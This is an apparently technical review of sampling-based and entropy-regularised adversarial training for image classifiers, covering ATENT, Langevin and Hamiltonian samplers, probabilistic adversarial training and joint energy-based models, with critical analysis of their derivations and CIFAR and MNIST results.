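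In those experiments, setting β = 0 recovers the older method, so the difference in accuracy between the two shows the effect of the entropy term. Zhao and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit datasets, averaging over ten runs. The entropy term raised accuracy from 35.70% to 42.00% on SVHN, from 58.65% to 63.98% on digits with photographic backgrounds, and from 47.18% to 49.80% on synthetic digits. On USPS, whose scanned digits look much like MNIST's, it lowered accuracy from 80.40% to 79.10%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it raised average accuracy on the unseen style from 69.9% to 72.2%.

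The largest test used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Averaged over four network architectures, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-100-C. An adversarial training baseline scored 72.8% and 44.8%. Compared with standard training, the gains were greatest for noise and glass blur, but accuracy fell slightly for fog, brightness and contrast. Zhao and colleagues left out AugMix, a strong method for this benchmark, because it relies on a predefined set of image operations.

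Searching for uncertain images helped with corruptions and changes of style, but these results don't measure robust accuracy inside a norm ball, so they can't replace a test against PGD. Researchers have since also used prediction entropy to guide diffusion models.

It also matters whether a method maximises entropy by choosing inputs or by training the model. Zhao and colleagues search for inputs on which the classifier is undecided, then train it to give the correct label. The reverse approach trains the model to be undecided about heavily altered inputs. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tested this on question-answering models. The models often failed to be undecided about kinds of alteration that were absent from training. Training on several kinds reduced that problem, but the models still did no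 better on questions from new sources, possibly because the altered inputs were too unnatural.

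## How does Langevin sampling draw adversarial examples near an input?

Langevin sampling follows the loss gradient and adds noise at every step. It needs no trained generator and targets the optimal density itself rather than an approximation such as a squashed Gaussian. The methods below differ in which density they target and how they keep samples close to the original image. In practice they use very little noise, and some are much closer to PGD than their derivations suggest.

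### PGD with noise as a sampler

Let the energy of a perturbation be minus its loss, E(δ) = −L(δ). One projected Langevin step is then

δ ← Π( δ + η∇L(δ) + σz ),

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and Π is the projection onto the norm ball. The small-step law for Langevin sampling, exp(−2ηE/σ²), then becomes exp(2ηL(δ)/σ²) inside the ball. The optimal density under an entropy term of weight λ was exp(L(δ)/λ). The two are the same when

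λ = σ²/(2η).

The entropy weight λ is therefore the sampler's temperature, so choosing a step size and a noise scale implicitly sets λ.

In the linear example from the previous section, each of the 3,072 pixel values could add about 0.001 to the loss, so each gradient entry is about 0.031. With η = 0.2, the gradient term in a Langevin step moves each value by about 1.6 of the 255 levels. A temperature of 0.0001 then requires noise with σ ≈ 0.0063, which is also about 1.6 levels, and the samples reach 90% of the possible rise in loss.

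Adding noise to standard PGD doesn't give exactly this sampler, because PGD takes the sign of the gradient. For a linear loss with gradient g, a sign step of size α leads to the density

p(δ) ∝ exp( 2α · Σ sign(gⱼ)δⱼ / σ² ),

in which every pixel value counts equally, however little it affects the loss. Noisy PGD still samples from a distribution, but not from exp(L(δ)/λ).

Projection also distorts the samples unless the steps are very small. Under the Gibbs density, a pixel value has zero probability of lying exactly on a face of the ball. In the example above, a value that projection has just placed on the face has about an 84% chance of being there after the next step, because the gradient keeps pushing it outwards. The samples produced in practice therefore have many values at exactly +ε or −ε, as PGD's samples do.

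### Hard and soft bounds

Projection at every step is a hard bound, and it guarantees that no training example lies outside the ball. A soft bound instead subtracts a distance penalty from the loss, so that the density becomes

p(δ) ∝ exp( (L(δ) − c‖δ‖²) / λ ).

This makes distant perturbations less probable but rules none of them out.

If the loss is linear with gradient g, this density is a Gaussian centred on g/(2c), with variance λ/(2c) for each pixel value. Under this soft bound, doubling the gradient doubles the mean perturbation, and the mean is close to zero for an image on which the loss is nearly flat. PGD will usually move even that image to the edge of the ball. A hard ℓ2 bound also nearly fixes the length of a random perturbation, because 95% of the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius.

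One penalty weight thus corresponds to a different effective budget for each image. A designer can tune c until the average perturbation length matches a chosen ε, but some perturbations will still be longer, and those samples are not guaranteed to keep their true label. The penalty has two advantages: the perturbation adapts to the image, and there are no faces where the sampler can get stuck.

### ATENT: a penalty on distance

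Jagatap and colleagues called their method adversarial training with entropy, or ATENT. They adapted it from Entropy-SGD, which samples around a network's weights to find flat regions of the training loss. Flatness in the weights didn't itself help against adversarial examples. On MNIST, a network trained with Entropy-SGD had a robust accuracy of 19.12% under an ℓ2 PGD attack, and ordinary training gave 19.40%. ATENT therefore samples around the images. Its density is

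p(x′) ∝ exp( L(x′) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² ),

set to zero wherever the loss exceeds a fixed ceiling. The Langevin step is

x′ ← x′ + η( ∇L(x′) + γ(x − x′) ) + √(2η)·s·z.

The first term in brackets moves the sample towards higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards the original image x. After the last Langevin step, the classifier trains on a running average of the losses along the path, in which the newest loss has weight 0.9.

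The step matches the stated density only if s = 1. Jagatap and colleagues used s = 0.001 in their main experiments, which by the formula above gives a temperature of s² = 0.000001. In the MNIST ℓ2 experiment, with γ = 0.05 and 784 pixels, noise alone would put samples from the stated density at a distance of about 125 from the original image, while the diagonal of the whole space of valid images is only 28. At the temperature they used, that distance is about 0.13, and the attack budget is 2. ATENT as run is therefore close to noise-free gradient ascent with a distance penalty.

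The sampling also stops before it converges. With η = 0.25, each Langevin step covers 1.25% of the remaining distance to the centre of the density, so 40 steps cover about 40%. The number of steps therefore limits the perturbation as much as γ does. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 experiments, Jagatap and colleagues chose γ so that the final perturbations were about as large as those used to train the models they compared against. This tuning keeps the perturbations within the norm budget on average.

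They first tried to penalise the ℓ∞ distance in the same way. The gradient of that distance is nonzero only for the pixel value that has changed most, so each step pulled back a single value, and the algorithm failed to converge. They replaced the penalty with clipping at the last step and found that this worked better than clipping at every step. They describe the clipping as a projection onto the ℓ∞ ball, which would strictly limit the final sample's distance from the input. However, the printed formula clips only the change made in the last step, which would leave the total perturbation unbounded.

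ATENT's robust accuracies are good but close to those of tuned baselines. Its MNIST ℓ2 network reached 77.21% under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 72.94% for PGD training and 76.08% for TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed versions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATENT scored 57.23% under a 20-step attack, while PGD training scored 47.04% when run to the end and 56.80% when stopped at its best point. ATENT's figure comes from the epoch at which its robust test accuracy peaked, so the fair comparison is with 56.80%, a gain of 0.4 points. MART, which gives extra weight to images that the classifier gets wrong, scored 57.39%.

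Jagatap and colleagues also used ATENT to attack their own CIFAR-10 classifier. At 2/255 it was about as strong as PGD, with the classifier still labeling 79.95% of images correctly under ATENT and 79.83% under PGD. ATENT was weaker than PGD in larger balls, with accuracies of 59.69% and 57.23% at 8/255, and 47.53% and 39.37% at 12/255. A more likely cause than the noise, which is probably too small to explain the gap, is ATENT's plain gradient step, which moves most pixel values less than a sign step would.

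Jagatap and colleagues used a lot of noise in one experiment, on randomised smoothing. They raised the noise per step to 0.12, which at η = 0.02 is a temperature of 0.36. In randomised smoothing, a classifier votes over many noisy copies of an image, and the resulting prediction is proven not to change within a certain radius of that image. The certified accuracy was 55.41%, compared with 58.1% for a TRADES network of the same size.

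ATENT's training step also doesn't match its stated objective, which is to minimise the expected loss under p. Because p depends on the classifier's weights, the exact gradient of that loss includes a term for how p shifts as the weights change, and an ordinary training step on the samples omits this term. The step instead uses the exact gradient of the smoothed maximum from the previous section, with the distance penalty built in. This is arguably the better objective, because it has the entropy term that the expected loss lacks.

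### A density proportional to the loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, used optimisation theory to derive their sampling approach. For one image, the worst-case loss is the smallest number t that is at least L(δ) for every δ in the ball. Finding t is a "semi-infinite" problem because it has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints.

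The standard treatment attaches a multiplier m(δ) ≥ 0 to each constraint and studies

t + ∫ m(δ)(L(δ) − t) dδ = t(1 − ∫ m(δ) dδ) + ∫ m(δ)L(δ) dδ.

Since t is now unconstrained, the minimum over t is minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to 1. They must therefore form a probability density over perturbations. The problem is then to maximise the expected loss under that density.

Robey and colleagues conclude that training doesn't need to find the worst perturbation, since the multipliers form a density and no density puts all its probability on one point. This needs a qualification, because expected loss alone still rewards densities that shrink towards the worst perturbation. The proof of their formula for the best density rules this out by capping ∫ m(δ)² dδ. With the cap, the solution is

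m(δ) ∝ max(0, L(δ) − μ),

where μ is a threshold. This is the same truncated shape that Wang, Gao and Xie obtained from a quadratic penalty. The cap does the work that an entropy term does elsewhere, and for any fixed cap the expected loss generally stays below the true maximum.

Nobody knows μ in advance, so Robey and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the density proportional to the loss. They call this an over-smoothed version of the optimum, and in high dimensions the smoothing is extreme. Suppose the loss is 3 at the image and varies linearly between 0 and 6 over the ball, with all 3,072 pixel values contributing equally. A sample from this density raises the loss by 0.0003 on average, whereas the worst perturbation raises it by 3. The density at the worst perturbation is only twice the density at the unperturbed image, and almost all points in the ball barely change the loss, so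 exact samples would be practically random noise.

The method works because its sampler doesn't draw such samples. Its update is

δ ← Π( δ + η·sign( ∇log L(δ) + √(2ηT)·ξ ) ),

where T is a temperature and ξ is Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The logarithm is what should make the density proportional to L instead of exp(L). But the logarithm of a positive number rises whenever the number does, so ∇log L and ∇L have the same signs. When the noise is small, the update is PGD's. Robey and colleagues point out that PGD is the limit as T goes to zero, and on CIFAR-10 they set the noise coefficient √(2ηT) to just 0.0001.

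Their other idea, which has a clearer effect, is to minimise the robust loss while keeping the loss on clean images below a limit ρ. During training, a weight ν on the clean loss rises when that loss exceeds ρ and falls when it is below ρ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a ResNet-18 (a modest-sized network), this gave the following results under PGD with 20 attack steps.

| Method | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
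|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Constrained method, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Constrained method, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Same sampler, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Same sampler, ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

With ν fixed, the best robust accuracy was 49.5%, about the same as TRADES, but accuracy on clean images was much better. Robust accuracy exceeded all the baselines only when ν could adapt. The CIFAR-10 runs also replaced the usual loss inside the sampler with the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, as TRADES does. These experiments mainly support the constraint on clean loss and offer little evidence that sampling beats optimisation.

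### Adding momentum

Plain Langevin sampling explores slowly because no step carries over the direction of the one before. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the sample momentum, simulates its motion for several steps, then accepts or rejects the end point. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to images, with a uniform distribution over the norm ball in place of a distance penalty. One run produces a sequence of adversarial examples.

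The sampler changes the standard algorithm in two ways. It uses a running average of past gradients as the momentum, with a step size that adapts to each pixel value, and it ends every step by projecting the result onto the norm ball around the input. These changes speed up the search, but the accept-or-reject test no longer guarantees samples from the intended density, because the test requires every move to be exactly reversible and these moves are not.

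Wang, Li and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, their method has a higher success rate than iterative attacks, in fewer steps, when the attacker can't see the target network, and a similar rate when it can. This is consistent with variety helping most when the attacker can only guess the gradient. For training, they use very short chains, an idea from contrastive divergence, which fits energy-based models using a few sampling steps started from real data.

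### The product of a "victim" and a "distance" distribution

ATENT's density has two factors, exp(L(x′)) and exp(−(γ/2)‖x′ − x‖²). Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, gave each factor a meaning of its own. They considered targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, and wrote

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′),

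with p_vic ∝ exp(−c₂·f(x′, target)) and p_dis ∝ exp(−c₁·D(x, x′)).

Here f is the classifier's loss for the target class and D is a distance. The victim distribution p_vic gives higher probability to images that the classifier assigns to the target class, whatever they look like. The distance distribution p_dis gives higher probability to images close to the original. With squared ℓ2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian around the original. Langevin sampling from the product of the two distributions follows the sum of their log-density gradients. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik proved that this is the same as Langevin sampling on a penalised attack objective that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

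Each factor can be examined alone. Samples from p_vic showed only vague digit shapes when the MNIST classifier had ordinary training, but clear digits when it had adversarial training. A robust classifier therefore captures fairly well what each class looks like. This is a problem for the attacker, because a sample from the product of the factors may contain real features of the target class, which makes its true label doubtful.

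The other benefit is that p_dis no longer has to be a Gaussian. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replaced it with a generative model fitted to the original image or to rotated, scaled and distorted copies of it. The samples can then differ greatly from the original in their pixels and still look natural, but this removes the norm bound. A later section covers a diffusion version of the same product.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

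*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) turned the product into a training method. It made the attack untargeted, so p_vic ∝ exp(c₂·f(x′, y)) gives higher probability to images with a higher loss for the correct class y. For each training image, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start from an image of uniform random noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 and clip to the valid pixel range.
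3. Take a gradient step of size 0.3 on the energy 0.3·‖x′ − x‖² − 0.42·f(x′, y), and clip again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 100 Langevin steps.
5. Train the classifier on the results, with each example's loss weighted in proportion to exp(−β·f).

The bound is soft, and the settings show what the sampler produces. In each Langevin step the distance term removes 18% of the difference between x′ and the original, so after 20 steps only 2% of the starting noise is left. The sample settles where the two gradients balance, at

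x′ − x ≈ 0.7·∇f(x′, y),

with leftover noise of about a third of a pixel level. In other words, the perturbation is almost deterministic. It is 0.7 times the loss gradient, with no sign function and no fixed length.

The aim is probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation from a stated distribution leaves the prediction correct. A classifier can do well on this measure and still fail against worst-case perturbations. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained on one-step examples resisted 88.88% of random perturbations at a scale of 0.1, but its robust accuracy under PGD was 0.01%. Probabilistic robustness suits random threats such as sensor noise, while worst-case robustness suits attackers who search for failures. Estimating probabilistic robustness by sampling can also miss rare failures. With 100 draws per image, as in these experiments, a failure with a probability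 of 0.1% is missed about nine times out of ten.

The test perturbations are also much larger than the usual budgets, because random noise needs to be this large to do damage. A scale of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the 8/255 allowed for PGD.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, switching from PGD training to the new method raised probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered robust accuracy under PGD (20 attack steps at 8/255) from 45.80% to 32.53%. The table also includes three other settings (WRN-50-2 is a larger network) and an ablation without the weights from step 5.

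| Dataset and network | Random noise: PGD training | Random noise: sampler, no weights | Random noise: sampler with weights | PGD attack: PGD training | PGD attack: sampler with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% | 79.81% | 80.62% | 45.80% | 32.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.98% | 79.25% | 82.19% | 46.54% | 31.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 59.83% | 59.78% | 22.48% | 17.50% |
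| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 58.99% | 63.98% | 67.12% | 24.04% | 17.26% |

The new method had the highest probabilistic robustness in every setting, but its margin over the best baseline was sometimes small. On the larger network, MART's probabilistic robustness was 81.93% on CIFAR-10 and 66.51% on CIFAR-100. MART had much better robust accuracy under PGD than the new method, but lower accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (69.87% against 78.26%).

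The noise figures seem to cover only images that the classifier gets right without noise, since the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 95.26% at a noise scale of 0.1 but classifies only 82.00% of unaltered images correctly. If so, the share of all test images that the smaller network still classifies correctly at scale 0.2 rises from about 63% to about 66%.

### What the KL bound proves

Zhang and colleagues justify their method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they interpret as pushing p_dis and p_vic apart. The measure of separation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing it out with the definition of p_vic gives

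KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) − log Z_vic = −H(p_dis) − c₂·E[f],

where Z_vic is the normalising constant of p_vic and E[f] is the average loss when the perturbation comes from p_dis. The entropy H(p_dis) doesn't depend on the classifier. Maximising the left side is therefore the same as minimising the average loss under random noise, and the victim distribution has dropped out.

The bound itself is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. If a classifier gets an input wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. Hence

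probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − E[f]/log 2.

An average loss of 0.1 guarantees at least 85.6% accuracy, while an average loss above 0.69 gives no guarantee. The result is correct, but it supports training on random noise, which is much simpler than sampling adversarial examples.

The density of p_adv is proportional to that of p_dis multiplied by exp(c₂·f), which makes harmful perturbations more likely. The importance weights, exp(−c₂·f), cancel this factor exactly. The paper's Theorem 5 proves that, with many perturbations per image, the weighted gradient converges to the average gradient under p_dis. In that limit, a weighted sample that took 100 Langevin steps to produce serves the same purpose as one random draw from p_dis. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

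The distributions in the theory don't match those in the experiments either, so a bound for one implies little about the others. With c₁ = 0.3, p_dis is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel value, cut off at the valid range of 0 to 1, which makes it close to uniform noise over all possible images. The sampler runs at a temperature of about 0.0000017, at which the same distance term gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.0017. The tests use scales from 0.1 to 0.2.

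### What could explain the gains

In practice the weights are almost equal. The algorithm draws one perturbation for each of 256 different images and weights them across the batch, so the full c₂ = 0.42 would give the hardest images almost no weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced c₂ with β = 0.001. With this value, an image with a loss of 5 has 99.5% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0. Their appendix shows that β = 0 gives plain training on the samples and β = c₂ gives the weights of Theorem 5, so the chosen value is 0.24% of the way from plain training to the theorem's weights.

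The paper's claim that the weighting "down-weights extreme outliers" is implausible when the weights are this close to equal. Yet in the ablation, the largest gain attributed to them is 3.1 points, on CIFAR-100 with the larger network. With the smaller network on the same dataset, the difference is −0.05 points. Adding the same weights to PGD training raised probabilistic robustness by 3.2 points in one setting and lowered it by 1.1 in another.

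The strangest result is for one-step training of the larger network on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy under PGD was 0.00% without the weights and 42.63% with them. Luck is a far more likely cause than a change of half a percent in the weights, because one-step training is known to collapse in some runs and not in others. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of about three points between single runs, including some in the table above, may mean little.

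The gains more likely come from the sampler than from the weights. Without any weights, the sampler beat PGD training in three of the four settings, by 2.8 to 12.9 points, and the largest gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Its perturbations differ from PGD's in both shape and size. PGD in the ℓ∞ norm moves along the signs of the gradient, while this sampler moves along the gradient itself, the direction that raises the loss most per unit of ℓ2 distance.

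ℓ2 distance is also what matters most for Gaussian noise. If the decision boundary were flat and lay at an ℓ2 distance r from the image, noise with standard deviation s would cross it with the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds r/s. For s = 0.2, that is 16% at r = 0.2 and 0.6% at r = 0.5. Real boundaries curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that training along the gradient could improve resistance to noise by moving the boundary further away in ℓ2.

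The same explanation accounts for the loss of robust accuracy without invoking outliers. The PGD baseline is trained and tested on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, while the sampler produces training perturbations of a different shape with no fixed budget. Images with small gradients get only small perturbations, so the classifier trains on fewer examples at the edge of the ℓ∞ ball.

The paper lacks three comparisons that would test this account: PGD training in the ℓ2 norm, the same sampler with σ and β set to zero, and plain training on random noise at the scales used in the test. The last is the most pressing, because it is the method that the KL bound and Theorem 5 actually support.

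## What happens when the classifier is itself the energy-based model?

The samplers in the previous section draw samples near one training image at a time, and most use the negative loss as the energy. A classifier's outputs also define an energy for every possible image, so one network can be both a classifier and a generative model of its training data. Several groups have trained such networks adversarially, hoping to improve both generation and robustness.

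### Logits as energies

A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]).

Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of these probabilities, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used that freedom to define a density over images. Their joint energy-based model keeps the network as it is and sets

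E(x, y) = −f(x)[y], so that p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z.

Summing p(x, y) over the classes gives an energy for the image alone:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]).

E(x, y) is the joint energy and E(x) is the marginal energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and recovers the softmax, so the class probabilities don't change.

Suppose one image has logits 2, 0 and −1, and another has logits 12, 10 and 9. Both get class probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. But their marginal energies are −2.17 and −12.17, so under the model the second image is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as probable as the first.

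Training maximises log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x). The log p(y | x) term is ordinary classification training. The gradient of the log p(x) term with respect to the weights θ is

∇log p(x) = (average of ∇E over samples from the model) − ∇E(x).

Each training step therefore lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images to which the model currently assigns high probability. If the two sets of images have the same distribution, these effects cancel on average.

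Grathwohl and colleagues sampled from the model using Langevin dynamics. For each batch, the algorithm takes images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replaces about 5% of them with uniform noise, runs 20 Langevin steps on E(x), and adds the results to the buffer. No norm ball limits these samples, and none starts from a training image.

On CIFAR-10, the model classified 92.9% of test images correctly and had an FID of 38.4. The same architecture trained only as a classifier reached 93.6%, so learning to generate images as well lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

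### Why this training is unstable

The generative part of the loss is E(real image) − E(sample), which has no lower bound. If the network can easily tell samples from real images, it can keep reducing the loss by pushing the two energies apart, without learning more about images. Only the sampler prevents this, by finding new low-energy images as fast as training removes the old ones. Grathwohl and colleagues describe a stable region in which real and generated images have energies in the same range.

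Their models regularly left that region. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with even higher energy than fresh noise. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than those of other samples, and the model diverged. Clipping gradients, clipping energies and skipping unusual samples did not fix this without hurting performance. Lowering the learning rate, taking more Langevin steps and restarting from a saved copy with a new random seed all helped. Starting every chain from fresh noise instead of using a buffer was more stable, but it required at least 80 Langevin steps per batch, and even those models eventually diverged.

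The samples also don't come from p(x). At the step size used, correct Langevin noise would have a standard deviation of √2, which would swamp pixel values that range from −1 to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01 instead, so this sampler too is close to plain gradient descent. The buffer also had the side effect of tying a sample's class to its age, with young chains almost always showing frogs and old ones cars.

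In the original tests, the model was much more robust than an ordinary classifier, but at many perturbation budgets it was less robust than adversarially trained ones. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) retested the published network in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* and measured a robust accuracy of only 6.11% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

### PGD as a biased sampler

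Adversarial training is much more stable, and the classifiers it produces can also generate recognisable images by gradient steps from noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, explain this by treating PGD as a way of sampling from the classifier's own density. Their starting point is that the cross-entropy loss is a difference of two energies:

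L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) = E(x, y) − E(x).

Without the sign function and the projection, a PGD step moves the image by α(∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x)). A Langevin step for p(x) moves it by −α∇E(x), plus noise. Both steps include −∇E(x), which leads towards images with higher probability under the model. PGD adds ∇E(x, y), which lowers the logit of the correct class. PGD is described as a biased sampler because of this extra term, and because it starts from a real image, stays inside the norm ball and uses no noise after its starting point.

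The bias is severe at the start of an attack. Suppose only two classes matter, the correct class y with probability 0.99 and a wrong class k with probability 0.01. Then −∇E(x) equals 0.99∇f(x)[y] + 0.01∇f(x)[k]. The PGD step subtracts ∇f(x)[y] from this, which leaves 0.01(∇f(x)[k] − ∇f(x)[y]) and removes almost all of the pull towards probable images. Once the attack has succeeded and class k has probability 0.99, the step is 0.99(∇f(x)[k] − ∇f(x)[y]), which moves towards probable images of class k. PGD therefore resembles sampling from p(x) mainly after it has fooled the classifier.

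Wang, Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to the weight update. Let x̂ be the adversarial example, and let ŷ be a label drawn from the classifier's prediction for it. Likelihood training raises f(x)[y] − f(x̂)[ŷ]. Adding and subtracting f(x̂)[y] splits this into

( f(x)[y] − f(x̂)[y] ) + ( f(x̂)[y] − f(x̂)[ŷ] ).

The gradient of the right-hand bracket, averaged over ŷ, equals the gradient of log p(y | x̂), which adversarial training follows. Adversarial training is therefore likelihood training with biased samples and without the left-hand bracket.

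The left-hand bracket suggested a new penalty, the square of f(x)[y] − f(x̂)[y]. On CIFAR-10, adding it to PGD training raised robust accuracy from 52.2% to 55.2% on a ResNet-18 and from 53.6% to 57.0% on a larger network. TRADES scored 54.3% and 57.0% on the same two networks. Robust accuracy was measured against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

The penalty works, but it supports the likelihood account less than it seems to. An attack usually lowers the correct class's logit, so f(x)[y] is higher than f(x̂)[y]. The penalty pulls the two together, whereas likelihood training would push them further apart, because it lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of samples.

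### Maximum-entropy sampling without labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues extended the account to networks trained without labels. Such a network, an encoder, turns an image x into a list of features g(x). The model assigns a pair of images the density p(x, x′) ∝ exp(g(x)·g(x′)), which is high when their features are similar. There is no class logit to climb, and Langevin sampling from this model would need real images for comparison. Their replacement, a maximum-entropy sampler, generates a whole batch together:

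1. Draw N noise images from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10 images.
2. For each image xᵢ, estimate its log-density, up to a constant, as log( (1/N) Σⱼ exp(g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ)) ), with the batch standing in for real images.
3. Move every image along the gradient that lowers the sum of these estimates, and add Gaussian noise.
4. Project each image onto an ℓ2 ball around its own noise image, and repeat from step 2.

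The negative of the average log-density is an entropy, so the procedure spreads the batch out in feature space. This entropy describes a set of generated images, unlike perturbation entropy or prediction entropy. The norm ball is also different because it surrounds a noise image, so it doesn't keep the generated images close to a training example.

This is a sampler only in a loose sense, because it moves each image towards lower estimated density, the opposite of what Langevin sampling does. It still improved the images a lot. FID fell from 141.54 for PGD-style generation to 44.86 with a ResNet-50 encoder, and from 74.27 to 41.80 with a ResNet-18. The encoders were adversarially trained beforehand without the sampler, so these results concern generation only.

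### Joint energy adversarial training

In 2021, Zhu and colleagues combined adversarial and energy-based training in a method called joint energy adversarial training, which works directly on the joint energy. They argued that adversarial training lowers and flattens this energy around real images, and that this is why robust classifiers can generate images.

For each training image, it picks a random point in the ℓ∞ ball, takes one step of size ε along the signs of ∇E(x, y), and clips the result to the ball. This gives an adversarial example x̂. It also produces a sample x̃ by Langevin steps on E(x), starting from noise or a buffer and with no norm bound. The weights then reduce

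L(x̂, y) + E(x̂) − E(x̃).

The adversarial example takes the place that the real image has in the joint energy-based model.

On CIFAR-10 this gave 85.16% accuracy on unaltered images, 30.55% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, and an FID of 38.24. Robust accuracy was five times that of the original joint energy-based model, while FID barely changed. But 30.55% is well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for PGD training under an attack with the same budget and number of steps. The single-step search may be one reason for the gap.

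### Energy-based joint distribution adversarial training

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared the joint energies of clean, adversarial and generated images across several classifiers. Adversarial training brought the energies of clean and adversarial images together, and joint energy-based models did the same for clean and generated images. Their method, energy-based joint distribution adversarial training, tries to align all three. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

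1. Generate images by Langevin steps on E(x), and compute the generative gradient of the joint energy-based model.
2. Perturb each real image by up to 8/255, then take five gradient steps that raise its joint energy, with no noise.
3. Compute a gradient intended to close the energy gap between these adversarial images and the clean ones.
4. Compute the cross-entropy gradient on the adversarial images.
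5. Add the three gradients with equal weight and update the network.

The generated images start from noise or, in newer variants, from a rough statistical summary of each class, and they are not confined to a norm ball. The adversarial images start from training images. Jiang and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ constraint on them, but their printed algorithm contains no projection.

The printed formulas for steps 1 and 3 also conflict. Each is the energy of clean images minus the energy of the other images, and the algorithm adds them before updating the weights. Lowering this difference is correct likelihood training in step 1, but in step 3 it widens the gap that the step should close. Raising it corrects step 3 but makes step 1 backwards. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to work from the released code.

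Step 3 confuses two energies when it assumes that adversarial images have high energy and so lie where the data is sparse. The plots show E(x, y), which rises in any attack that lowers the correct class's logit. The density p(x) depends on E(x), which standard attacks lower, according to an analysis by Mirza and colleagues (2024). The classifier's density is then higher at adversarial images than at clean ones, as one would expect if PGD is a biased sampler.

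It is also unsurprising that a small gap in joint energy goes with robustness, because the gap is the amount by which an attack lowers the correct class's logit. On CIFAR-10, the gap averaged 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 1.46 after PGD training and 0.89 for the new method.

Jiang and colleagues built the method on JEM++ and SADA-JEM, two variants of the joint energy-based model that are more stable than the original. The table gives their results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, next to the adversarial training baseline with the highest AutoAttack score.

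| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 attack steps | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline (LAS-AWP) | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% | not reported |
| New method with JEM++ | 90.30% | 64.88% | 64.78% | 39.67 |
| New method with SADA-JEM | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% | 27.42 |

The claims in the paper's abstract and introduction need some care, since the introduction attributes the PGD figure of 68.76% to AutoAttack. The ImageNet test used 100 of the dataset's 1,000 classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In that test, the JEM++ version scored 63.02% on unaltered images, 34.50% under PGD and 32.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.52% under AutoAttack for the best baseline. Jiang and colleagues give no FID for ImageNet.

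A lead of more than ten points on CIFAR-10 is reason to check that the attacks worked. The supplement to *Your Classifier Can Do More* reports AutoAttack's component attacks separately for the JEM++ version. The strongest left 64.46% of images correctly classified. Another, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, left 90.52%, about the same as with no attack. When one gradient-based attack fails completely and another succeeds on a quarter of the images, either the network's gradients are unusual or something went wrong in the run.

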